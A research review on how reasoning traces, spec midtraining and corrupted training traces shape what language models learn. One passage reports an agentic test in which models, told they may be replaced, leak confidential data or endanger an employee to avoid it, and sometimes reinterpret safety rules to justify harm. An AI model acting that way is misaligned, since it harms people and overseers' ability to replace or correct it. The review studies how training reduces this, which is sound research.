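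This argument relies on an imperfect analogy. The agents were small networks with no prior training on language, and they learned a few stock sentence forms through a huge number of repetitions. A language model has already learned what "texture" means and which reasons are plausible, so it might learn more from a single explanation, or give less weight to one that seems unlikely. It also produces the explanation and the answer through the same output, one after the other, whereas the agents had a separate output for each.

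Lampinen and colleagues did test a language model in the 2023 study, but they only prompted it and did not train it. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, four example games in text form. Only two of three features, such as colour and shape, ever mattered in the examples, and the third mattered in the test game. The model could identify this new feature by experimenting when the examples contained explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but failed when they contained neither. The experiment shows that explanations in a prompt can affect how a model uses the examples beside them, but it provides no evidence about what a model would learn from training on the same text.

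### Two sets of values from the same cheese preferences

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and its fellows program, applied the ambiguous design to language model training. They begin by observing that examples of good behaviour often leave open why the behaviour is good. Some developers write a document, called a model spec or constitution, that describes how their model should behave. Midtraining on a spec means training the model on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec, after pretraining and before the model learns from example conversations.

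In their simplest experiment, the example conversations express preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Such a preference might reflect a liking for things that are cheap and easy to get, a liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that based the preferences on affordability and another on pro-American values. They midtrained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, each on documents about one of the specs, and then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

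The researchers tested both values on topics unrelated to cheese. When asked about subjects such as art, transportation and fashion, the copy with the affordability documents consistently preferred the cheaper items. The copy with the pro-America documents took more pro-American positions when asked for opinions on economic and cultural matters. Other copies, which got the documents and some general instruction training but no cheese conversations, showed the values less strongly. The results are averages over four training runs.

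That last comparison matters because documents in praise of affordability could make a model favour cheap things without affecting what it learns from the cheese. To separate the two effects, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, compared all four combinations of documents and cheese. If T measures how strongly a model shows a value, the quantity of interest is

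[T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)].

The first bracket is how much the documents raise T for a model that also gets the cheese conversations, and the second is how much they raise it for a model that doesn't. If the documents raise T by 0.25 with the cheese conversations and by 0.10 without them, the difference is 0.15. If they raise it by 0.25 either way, the difference is zero, and the cheese conversations did nothing to bring out the value.

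Baines and colleagues ran this test on six models with both values. Of the 12 estimates, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The effects varied a lot between models. Their Llama model showed the largest effect for the pro-America value, 0.16, and none for affordability. Mistral's Nemo showed the largest effect for affordability, 0.20, and none for the pro-America value. In three of the six models, midtraining on the pro-America documents produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them.

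The replication used a single training run per condition, and it was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code weren't available. But it tested more models and suggests the effect is real in some of them but can't be counted on in a new one.

### A stricter test with ships

Baines and colleagues also designed a setting with fewer confounders, an invented world of sea trade in which the model assigns crews to voyages. Because the world is fictional, the model should have few prior associations with its rules. Under the Coin rule, the cheapest crew gets the job. Under the Charter rule, the job goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, with further tie-breakers if necessary. Price plays no part in the Charter.

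The researchers midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow one rule or the other. Every copy then got the same 8,192 examples, in which both rules select the same crew. The model's response made up about 2% of each example, too little to include reasoning. On new cases where the rules selected different crews, the copy midtrained on the Charter followed the Charter 90% of the time, and the copy midtrained on Coin chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

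The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones whose responses followed the rule that conflicted with the midtraining. The first copy's rate of following the Charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the second copy's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues take this as a sign that midtraining is brittle, and it is brittle for a developer whose data contains a few bad examples.

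The reversal isn't surprising as evidence about learning, though. Once the 164 examples are in the data, "choose the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 examples and "follow the Charter" fits only 98% of them, so a model trained to fit the data should switch to the first rule. The documents, which had determined the outcome when the answers fit both rules, mattered much less once the answers favored one.

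### Values, rules and reasoning in more realistic tests

In a test closer to deployment, Li and colleagues had models act as a company's email agent. The model learns from the emails that it may be replaced, and it can leak confidential data or put an employee in danger to prevent that. They midtrained two of Alibaba's Qwen models on a spec about self-preservation, then fine-tuned them on ordinary one-turn conversations. The rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B.

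This experiment also compared fine-tuning conversations with and without reasoning traces before the response. Fine-tuning with traces but no midtraining left harmful behaviour at 48% in Qwen2.5-32B and 14% in Qwen3-32B. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning without traces led to lower rates in both models. With much more fine-tuning data, up to 80,000 conversations, fine-tuning with traces alone matched midtraining without traces in Qwen3-32B, and both methods brought the rate close to zero. So midtraining documents can partly replace traces in the fine-tuning data, and enough traces can sometimes make the documents unnecessary. The experiment doesn't show which rule a trace leads a model to learn, because the conversations weren't designed to fit two specific rules equally well.

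The order of training also differed. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a co-author explains that midtraining normally comes before a model learns to chat, but that the email tests used models that had already had instruction training. These models started with much more learned behaviour than the cheese models, which had very little.

Baines and colleagues retested the released Qwen models and got similar rates. They also rebuilt the training with some responses that contradicted the spec. When 2% of the responses did so, harmful behaviour in Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% to 31%. Without midtraining, the rate was 65% at the same 2%, so the midtraining documents gave partial protection here.

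Li and colleagues also varied what the spec contained. One version listed five rules, a second added the values behind them, and a third instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but the values did more to stop models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with the values and to 12% with the subrules. Extra detail therefore explains part of the improvement, but the values seem to help beyond that.

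Google DeepMind used the same method on Gemini 3 Flash and got more mixed results. Midtraining helped on most but not all of the safety tests, and the researchers worked for many weeks before they got any benefit. Their early midtrained models could list the intended traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation, which shows that a model can learn to state a principle well before it acts on it. The experiment provides little evidence about how a model chooses between rules, because Google DeepMind did not train models on rival specs with the same conversations.

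### From documents to traces

The midtraining experiments are closer to the question than the agent experiments because they train language models. But the agents' explanations came with the episodes they explained, and in this respect midtraining is further from the question. Its documents are not attached to any question, and the model finishes training on them before it sees the ambiguous examples. In the cheese experiment, both copies of the model get the same questions and answers, with no reasoning trace between question and answer, and differ only in their starting weights.

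An experiment could instead vary the trace by starting both copies from the same weights and putting the reasons into the cheese conversations. One copy would train on responses that begin by saying cream cheese is cheap and easy to find, and the other on responses that begin by calling it an American favourite. All the responses would then state the same preference. After training, both copies would take the tests about art and politics. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* takes a step toward this experiment by putting reasons into the responses.

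Reasons in traces might work better than reasons in documents, because the model would see the reason with every answer it is meant to explain. But they might work worse if the model only learns to copy "cream cheese" from the previous sentence and learns nothing about how to choose a painting.

The ship experiments show that even a trace full of the right concepts may not decide the answer. Baines and colleagues used a Gemma 4 model from Google to compare training methods on the ambiguous assignments. After supervised fine-tuning, the copy midtrained on the Charter followed it 34% more often than a control copy. After reinforcement learning without reasoning, the difference was 8%. When the model was allowed to reason, reinforcement learning slightly reduced the advantage that midtraining had given it. Yet in its traces, the model often used the Charter's concepts to narrow down the crews,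 sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the midtraining documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Either way, it behaved much like the rule that writes out the check for multiples of 100 and then accepts the number.

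## Small models trained from scratch on swapped or scrambled traces

If a model can write out the Charter's criteria and then choose the cheapest crew anyway, its answers may not depend much on the content of its traces. One blunt test is to train a model on traces swapped in from other problems and measure its accuracy. Two studies by overlapping teams did this, one with mazes and one with iGSM word problems, and their results seem to contradict each other.

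Both studies used synthetic tasks because a program can check every step of a trace, which it can't do for reasoning in ordinary English. They also trained their main models from random weights, because a pretrained model might already be able to solve the problems and need to learn only the answer format. Any trace would then look useless. But a model trained only on mazes can't show how traces interact with what a pretrained language model has already learned.

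### Mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid in which some cells are walls. The models answer with a plan, which is a list of moves up, down, left or right. A plan counts as correct if it reaches the goal without entering a wall, even if a shorter route exists. The models had the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, with a vocabulary of 944 tokens and about 380 million parameters.

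The traces record runs of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells it has found but not yet explored. For each one, it adds the number of steps from the start to the number of steps that would remain if there were no walls, and it always explores the cell with the lowest total. Suppose the start is at column 1, row 3, the goal is at column 2, row 5, and the only free cells next to the start are the ones directly above and below it. The trace would include these lines:

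```
close 1 3 c0 c3
create 1 4 c1 c2
create 1 2 c1 c4
close 1 4 c1 c2
```

"Close" means A\* explores a cell, and "create" means it adds a new cell to its list. In the first line, A\* explores the start, which is 0 steps from itself and at least 3 from the goal. In the next two lines, it adds the start's neighbours. The cell above has a total of 1 + 2 = 3 and the cell below has 1 + 4 = 5, so A\* explores the cell above in the last line. The search continues this way until A\* explores the goal, and the plan might then be up, up, right. In a real maze, the trace often runs to thousands of tokens.

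The researchers' checker replays the trace line by line. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, creates a cell that isn't next to the one just explored, closes a cell that isn't on the list, or leads to a different plan from the one the model gives. For the swapped traces, they randomly reassigned the A\* traces among the training mazes, so each maze kept its correct plan but got the trace of a search through another maze with a different start and goal.

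They trained on 500,000 mazes from each of two generators. Wilson's algorithm produces mazes without loops, so only one route joins any two cells. The other generator, taken, like the trace format, from *Beyond A\** (2024), turns 30% to 50% of the cells into walls at random, which can leave several routes. They then tested each model on 1,000 new mazes from each of five generators: these two, Kruskal's algorithm and depth-first search, which also make mazes without loops, and the "drunkard's walk", which makes open caves.

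| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no trace | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, valid traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, valid traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

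(The figures are percentages of correct plans.)

On Wilson mazes, the model trained on swapped traces did about as well as the one trained on valid traces, and both scored about 70 points higher than the no-trace control. With random walls, the swapped-trace model outscored the valid-trace model on every kind of maze tested, by 33 points on the kind they had trained on. Yet none of the traces that the swapped-trace models wrote passed the checker.

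The random-wall result is fairly solid. It held when the researchers repeated the training from different starting weights and when they reshuffled the traces. They report no such repeats for the Wilson models, so a three-point lead there means little. They also report no control trained without traces on the random-wall mazes, so it is unclear how much of the 89.1% a model could have learned from the plans alone.

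The researchers then gave each model a round of reinforcement learning on 10,000 new mazes of the kind it had trained on.

| Training mazes and traces | Test mazes | Correct plans, before → after | Valid traces among correct plans, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, valid | Wilson | 79.9 → 89.6 | 97.1 → 98.2 |
| Wilson, valid | Depth-first | 54.0 → 62.4 | 87.4 → 92.9 |
| Wilson, swapped | Wilson | 83.3 → 99.5 | 0 → 0 |
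| Wilson, swapped | Depth-first | 52.6 → 81.9 | 0 → 0 |
| Random walls, valid | Random walls | 56.2 → 89.1 | 81.1 → 43.4 |
| Random walls, valid | Wilson | 40.8 → 63.7 | 89.0 → 52.1 |
| Random walls, swapped | Random walls | 89.1 → 98.5 | 0 → 0 |
| Random walls, swapped | Wilson | 45.8 → 69.0 | 0 → 0 |

Every model in the table found more correct plans, including the one trained on valid traces from random-wall mazes, even as that model's traces got much worse. Starting from swapped traces was not a disadvantage, and the Wilson model that had never been trained on a relevant trace ended up solving nearly every Wilson maze.

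### Word problems

Puduppully and colleagues applied the same swap to iGSM, training smaller models, with 124 million parameters, on a constant supply of new problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine). The salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The problem also includes irrelevant information about walruses in an estuary. The model has to work out how many organs the salt marsh has. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, so every result is between 0 and 22.

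1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees in the marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: also 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which wraps around to 16.
5. Organs in the marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which wraps around to 14.

That makes five operations, and each one after the first uses an earlier result. The problem doesn't state the fourth and fifth quantities, so the model has to work out that they exist.

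To scramble a trace, the researchers randomly reordered the tokens in its opening sentences and left the rest intact. The percentages below are shares of sentences, not tokens. Because the researchers always scrambled whole sentences, the 10% setting affected 21% of the tokens on average.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
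| First 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

(The figures are percentages of correct answers. Always answering zero scores about 15%, because a single zero can carry through a chain of multiplications.)

The model trained on swapped traces averaged 81.7% accuracy, and the no-trace control did better. The 81.7% comes mostly from short problems. With five operations, the swapped-trace model got 96.5% right and the no-trace control 98.2%. With ten, they got 36.6% and 58.2%. At 20 operations and beyond, neither was much better than always answering zero. Matching each swapped trace to the right number of operations didn't help, and a second training run of the swapped-trace model gave almost the same results. So in iGSM, the model learned nothing useful from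 swapped traces beyond what it learned from the answers, and the traces probably interfered with its learning.

The swapped-trace model wrote practically the same trace for two different problems, one about the bones of sharks and the other about the animals in a "newt nook". Each trace was three sentences about canned peas and canned broth in which every quantity was zero, but the answers that followed, 11 and 7, were both correct. The repetition makes sense because nothing in a training question helped to predict the trace that followed, so a model that always picks the most likely next token will write much the same trace every time.

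A model seems able to use values from a lightly shuffled trace, though unreliably, even though the trace looks more like nonsense. In one output, the model trained with 30% of the sentences shuffled wrote a garbled block and then tidy sentences, two of which used the values 13 and 22. These values were correct, although no readable step had computed them, and the model had apparently taken them from the block. In another output, it needed the value 19, took a 5 that belonged to a different quantity, and got the answer wrong. Heavier shuffling made the block useless. Models trained with 75% or more of the sentences shuffled rarely reached an answer on the longer problems, and scored below 2%.

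Changing the content of valid traces also affected accuracy. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, including those the answer didn't need. On problems with 20 operations, it got 75.3% right, less than the model trained on the shortest valid traces. On problems with 23 operations, it got 68.7%, and 67.0% in a second run, while three runs with the shortest traces got between 47.3% and 58.5%. Results at that length vary a lot between runs, so this advantage is only suggestive. A likely reason for the higher scores is that the extra steps gave the model practice at writing longer derivations.

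### Why the mazes and the word problems disagree

Puduppully and colleagues offer an explanation but didn't test it. The unfamiliar mazes had new layouts on a grid of the same size, whereas the harder word problems needed more steps in a row. A model that writes down nothing useful has to carry out all these steps inside the network, which can only manage a limited number. This explanation fits the swapped-trace model's steady decline as problems went from five operations to fifteen.

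Testing the explanation would require mazes with longer traces. Valmeekam and colleagues tried these but report results only for valid traces. They trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A\* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, 35.0% of those that needed 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and 16.2% of those that needed up to 4,500. The two studies' results would be consistent if a swapped-trace model did even worse than this on the longest mazes. If it did better, the number of steps could not be the whole explanation.

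Other evidence suggests that even valid traces can hurt performance when they are long. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether statements in propositional logic are true. One group learned to write a proof before the verdict, and the other to give only the verdict. Both groups trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and were then tested on statements with longer proofs. Writing proofs generally helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short. On a narrow family of statements about fitting pigeons into holes, which need very long proofs, the verdict-only models did better by as much as 50 percentage points. A major reason was that the models writing proofs often failed to finish them.

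Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in tiny one-layer networks trained from scratch. The networks had to decide whether one symbol leads to another along a chain, and the test pairs were further apart than the training pairs. Doubling the number of chains cut the accuracy of networks without traces to about a quarter but did not affect networks with traces. However, doubling a network's width let it learn chains twice as long without traces and only about 1.4 times as long with them. None of these experiments used swapped traces, but they show that the benefit of a valid trace depends on the structure of the task, and that a valid trace can become a disadvantage.

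The mazes may be an example of this. Across the five sets of test mazes, the checker could not parse 36% of the traces from the Wilson model trained on valid traces and 31% of those from its random-wall counterpart. For the swapped-trace models, the figures were 10% and 4%. A model trained on valid traces has to keep its trace consistent with the given maze for thousands of tokens, while a swapped-trace model can write any plausible search. Given 100 trivial grids with the start and goal in open space, a Wilson model trained on valid traces solved five and often kept writing until it hit the 32,000-token limit.

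These failures are common enough to explain swapped traces' lead over valid ones in the random-wall mazes. Averaged over the five test sets, the lead was 17 points, and the difference in unparseable traces was 27 points. Reinforcement learning reduced the valid-trace model's unparseable traces from 31% to 22%, and the lead shrank to 9 points. But this is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't test whether making valid traces easier to write would eliminate the lead. The failures also don't explain why swapped traces were so much better than no traces.

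One possible reason is that any long trace, relevant or not, allows extra computation. Meaningless text can help some models that are already trained. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, on solving systems of equations without reasoning in words. Its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it first wrote 25 dots, and to 45.8% when it counted to 25 instead. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also reports gains from filler text, but they depended heavily on the task and the kind of filler, and never matched those from real reasoning.

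Training experiments point to a similar limit. Puduppully and colleagues cite work by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, who trained models to write filler tokens in place of reasoning. This worked almost as well as written reasoning on a task whose parts a network can handle in parallel, but filler did not seem to replace reasoning that has to go step by step. A maze may suit parallel work better than the manatee problem, which is a chain of steps, because a network could in principle examine many corridors at once. The maze study had no control with filler of the same length, so it did not test whether extra computation explains its results. In iGSM, extra computation clearly wasn't enough, because the swapped-trace model had the extra passes and still did worse than the no-trace control.

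The two no-trace controls also differ in the amount of training data, which could make the swapped traces look better in one study than in the other. The maze models trained on 500,000 different mazes, and the iGSM models on about 51 million different problems. Traces can reduce the number of examples a learner needs, so the maze control may have had too few. In the maze study, a pretrained 8-billion-parameter model learned to solve Wilson mazes almost perfectly from plans alone, so the task doesn't require a trace. Neither study reports how its no-trace control improves with more data.

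The answers also differ. An iGSM answer is a single number, while a maze plan is a long list of moves. The model can use the moves it has already written to work out the next one, so the plan can partly serve as a trace. In mazes with loops, any of several routes is correct. The swapped-trace model trained on random walls did best in these mazes, scoring 95.4% in caves and 89.1% among random walls, but no more than 51.0% in any maze without loops. This fits the idea that having several correct routes helped the model, but the researchers didn't vary the number of correct routes.

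Valmeekam and colleagues, like Kambhampati and colleagues, prefer the explanation that a trace helps because it follows a regular pattern, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with the problem. The researchers partly tested this explanation by swapping only some of the traces in a set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. As the share of swapped traces grew, accuracy first fell and then recovered, and models trained on the fully swapped set matched or beat those trained on the valid set. Models trained with a quarter, a half and three quarters of the traces swapped solved 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0% of new Wilson mazes.

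Mixing right and wrong traces may be worse than swapping every trace, because a model can learn to ignore a trace that is always irrelevant, but not one that is usually right. Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Explicit CoT Training*, give an example of the effect of a few wrong traces. They trained small networks from scratch on invented facts that work like "Paris is the capital of France" and "France is in Europe". A two-step question combines two such facts, as in "Which continent contains the country whose capital is Paris?", and its trace is the single word "France".

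The networks learned some facts only individually and others also in combination. Without traces, a network never learned to combine the facts it had seen only individually, even after millions of training steps. With traces, a two-layer network combined them with 99.4% accuracy. Yao and colleagues then replaced the middle entity with a random one in some of the two-step training examples, while keeping the final answer correct. Accuracy fell to 51.3% with 5% of the examples corrupted, and to 0.3% with 40%. The corrupted examples didn't include any of the facts used in this test, so the drop wasn't just due to the network learning a few facts wrongly.

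Consistency can therefore explain why a complete swap does less harm than a partial one. It can't explain why swapped traces helped in the mazes, because the swapped traces in iGSM were just as consistent and didn't help. The most plausible combination of these explanations is that valid A\* traces were hard to write, which held back the models trained on them, and that the maze control had too little data, which made any trace look good. Both could be checked with the existing mazes.

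### Valid traces and useful traces

Training on valid traces doesn't guarantee that a model will write them. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model only on valid traces, but some of its correct answers still followed invalid ones: 0.5% on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% with 20 and 31.6% with 23. Doubling the amount of training hardly changed these percentages. The same thing happens in mazes, and Valmeekam and colleagues also found correct plans after invalid traces when they checked the original *Beyond A\** models.

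Most of the correct answers that follow invalid traces seem to come from formal mistakes or harmless errors, so they give little reason to think that the model often works out the answer in some hidden way and writes the trace for show. On problems with 23 operations, 750 correct answers came after invalid traces. In 366 of them, the trace contained a formal mistake, most often a line that the checker couldn't parse, such as one where the model wrote a capital U for a quantity it had called u. Another 377 traces contained a step with the wrong inputs, but in 353 of these the error had no effect because the wrong input led to the same value or a later step multiplied the result by zero. In the manatee problem, for instance, using the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands would make the trace invalid but wouldn't change the result, because both are 21. Such coincidences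 are common when every number is below 23 and many are zero, so the rate of 31.6% probably wouldn't carry over to ordinary arithmetic.

A trace can be useful without being valid. The model trained on valid traces got 58.0% of the 23-operation problems right, against 17.7% for the no-trace control, even though many of its own traces contained errors. The model trained with 10% shuffling did just as well and never wrote a valid trace. In both cases the trace held intermediate results that the model could use later, but passing the checker requires much more than that. A few traces passed the checker and still led to wrong answers. In one, for example, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, which the checker missed because it tests only which quantities go into a step.

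Some features of a trace that look like good reasoning may come from the training data. Models trained on the shortest valid traces almost never compute anything unnecessary, which earlier researchers took as a sign of planning. But every training problem asks for the last quantity in the chain, which no other quantity depends on. Two rules therefore fit the data equally well: computing what the question needs, and computing everything that leads to the last quantity. Puduppully and colleagues distinguished between these rules by asking about a different quantity in the same problem text.

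The model mostly followed the first rule. In problems with 20 operations, the share of correct answers that came with unnecessary steps rose only from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in a version with many more irrelevant sentences it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Around nine in ten of the unnecessary steps belonged to the chain for the original question. Training on the traces had given the model a slight tendency to finish the original calculation, which tests with the usual questions could not have revealed.

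## Pretrained models fine-tuned on wrong traces with right answers

The maze and iGSM studies started from random weights because fine-tuning a pretrained model may mainly teach it when to use a skill it already has and how to lay out the result. If so, wrong traces might do little damage. But they might also do more damage than in a model trained from scratch, because they could degrade the existing skill.

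A low score before fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested Qwen3-1.7B on bAbI, a set of simple reading-comprehension questions. The model scored 0% when they only prompted it and 97.9% after they fine-tuned it on 3,773 questions and answers without traces. It could probably already answer many of the questions and learned from fine-tuning to write its answers in the form that the scoring accepts, since so few examples seem unlikely to have taught it to read.

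### Question answering with the wrong fact in the trace

Bhambri and colleagues chose questions whose reasoning splits into two parts that a program can check. For example, one passage contains ten statements about the career of Morus Hasratyan, and the question asks who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A correct trace names the type of question (here, "during") and quotes the sentence about the museum. For the incorrect traces, they picked a wrong type and a wrong sentence but kept the correct answer.

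The questions came from three datasets: CoTemp QA, which has questions like this one; Microsoft's MARCO, which has real search queries; and bAbI. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each kind of fine-tuning.

| Questions and model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
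| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Incorrect traces led to clearly better answers than correct ones in two of the seven rows, both with small models on CoTemp QA. Correct traces did better by 5 to 8 points in three rows. The other two differences are small enough to be chance, given test sets of a few hundred to a thousand questions. So the advantage of incorrect traces is real, but it doesn't hold across datasets and doesn't appear in the larger model.

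On CoTemp QA, the small models did about as well with incorrect traces as with none, or slightly better, and noticeably worse with correct ones. The gap between correct and incorrect traces therefore seems to come more from the correct traces hurting performance than from the wrong facts helping. Across the whole table, correct traces clearly beat the no-trace control only once, for Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO. These models apparently learn little they can use from traces that label the question and quote a sentence.

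After training on correct traces, both small models quoted the right sentence for about 79% of CoTemp questions but gave fully correct answers to only 53% and 40%, so quoting the wrong sentence wasn't their main problem. Incomplete answers may explain part of the gap, since some questions have more than one answer and the models left out a correct one more often than they added a wrong one.

The incorrect training traces contained only wrong sentences, but after training on them, Qwen3-1.7B quoted the right sentence for 57% of CoTemp questions and Llama-3.2-1B for 74%. On MARCO, the models trained on incorrect traces quoted the right sentence more often than those trained on correct traces. Perhaps the models kept their existing ability to find relevant text, or perhaps the check is too lenient. On bAbI, however, the same training reduced the figure to zero.

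Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learn the form of a trace and ignore its meaning. In support, they report that in the models trained on incorrect traces, correct traces and correct answers occurred together no more often than chance would predict. We would expect this when the training traces are never correct, so it is weak evidence about whether a model trained on correct traces uses them.

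They also trained models on much longer traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written for CoTemp QA, keeping those that ended in the right answer. For every model except Qwen3-8B, these traces gave the highest accuracy and the short correct traces gave the lowest. In ratings by 100 people, who each saw only one type of trace, the short ones were the easiest to follow and DeepSeek-R1's were the hardest. The training sets weren't fully matched, because the researchers dropped the questions that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. Still, the result suggests that the "correct traces" column is a poor measure of what good reasoning can add.

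### Arithmetic errors, then reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) put realistic mistakes into the worked solutions of GSM8K. They based their six kinds of error on 601 failed solutions from an earlier training run. In one problem, two-thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those students have black hair, and 6 students have both. The original solution computes 6 × 2 = 12 students with brown eyes and then 12 × 3/2 = 18 students in total. One kind of error turns the division into a multiplication, so the last step becomes 12 × 3 × 2 = 72.

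They trained OLMo-2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on 361 versions of the data: one clean version and every combination of six kinds of error, two error positions, ten levels of corruption from 10% to 100%, and three ways of pairing a trace with an answer. The three pairings were a wrong trace with the wrong answer it led to (such as 72), a wrong trace with the right answer (18), and a right trace with a wrong answer.

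Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning was 43.61% with clean data and averaged 13.80% when every example was corrupted, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Two-thirds of the corrupted versions contain wrong answers, so the drop can't be attributed to bad reasoning alone. Only the versions with wrong traces and right answers change the reasoning while keeping the answer fixed. When Misra and colleagues plot the three pairings of trace and answer separately, wrong traces with right answers reduce accuracy the least, and right traces with wrong answers reduce it the most.

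The paper doesn't report accuracy for each pairing, only an average of 13.80% at full corruption. The three pairings count equally and none can score below zero, so the best of them must score between 13.8% and 41.4% (3 × 13.80). Wrong traces with right answers therefore lowered the model's accuracy by somewhere between 2 and 30 points.

It makes sense that right traces with wrong answers did the most damage. A model trained on them learns to correctly work out 18 and then report some other number.

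Misra and colleagues then gave every model reinforcement learning on the original GSM8K questions. Average accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption, and the worst model ended only 1.83 points below the 60.71% that followed clean fine-tuning. Accuracy before reinforcement learning was almost uncorrelated with accuracy afterwards. Even wrong answers in the fine-tuning data had little lasting effect on accuracy. But the reinforcement learning rewarded accuracy on this kind of problem, so if the traces had also taught a habit that didn't affect the score, it would have done little to remove that habit.

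Some fine-tuning was still necessary, because reinforcement learning alone reached only 35.00%. In one version, the researchers fine-tuned the model on just eight examples, each with a trace of a single wrong sum. One example asks for 655 + 115, and both the trace and the final answer give 26. After these eight examples and the same reinforcement learning, the model scored 69.30%, almost nine points more than after thousands of correct worked solutions.

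The eight answers are wrong too, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the traces from that of the answers. It is better evidence about format. Examples like these can't teach arithmetic, but they show where the reasoning starts and ends and that four hash signs come before the final answer. The test grader accepts answers only in that layout, and the model that skipped fine-tuning wrote badly formatted traces. If the grader during training was equally strict, that model would have received little reward even when its reasoning was right. The pretrained model also seems to have had much of the skill before fine-tuning. With 32 attempts per problem, the model trained with reinforcement learning alone solved 80.1% of the test problems at least once, and the advantage of fine-tuning first shrank to less than ten percentage points.

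Eight correct sums led to only 60.93%, but this was probably an unlucky run rather than a sign that training on wrong sums works better. With sets of 16 to 256 examples, correct sums also beat the worked solutions, by up to 9.11 points, and wrong sums never did much better than correct ones overall. Misra and colleagues suspect that long training on detailed solutions narrows the range of approaches a model tries during reinforcement learning. They can't separate the effect of the detail from that of the number of examples, because both changed together.

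### Scrambled steps in long traces

Both studies used short traces. In an earlier paper, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) corrupted the long traces of a reasoning model, in which the model tries an approach, checks it, and often abandons it for another. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics problems with traces and solutions from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

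| Training traces | Accuracy (%) | Final answers in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 | |
| Original | 66.3 | Right |
| Leading to wrong answers | 63.1 | Wrong |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0 | Possibly altered |
| All digits randomized | 2.7 | Possibly altered |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | Right |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | Right |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 | Right |

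Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a long trace matters but the content of its individual steps hardly does. Their best-known evidence is that training on wrong answers lowers performance by only 3.2 points. But those examples differ from the originals in both the trace and the final answer, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the trace.

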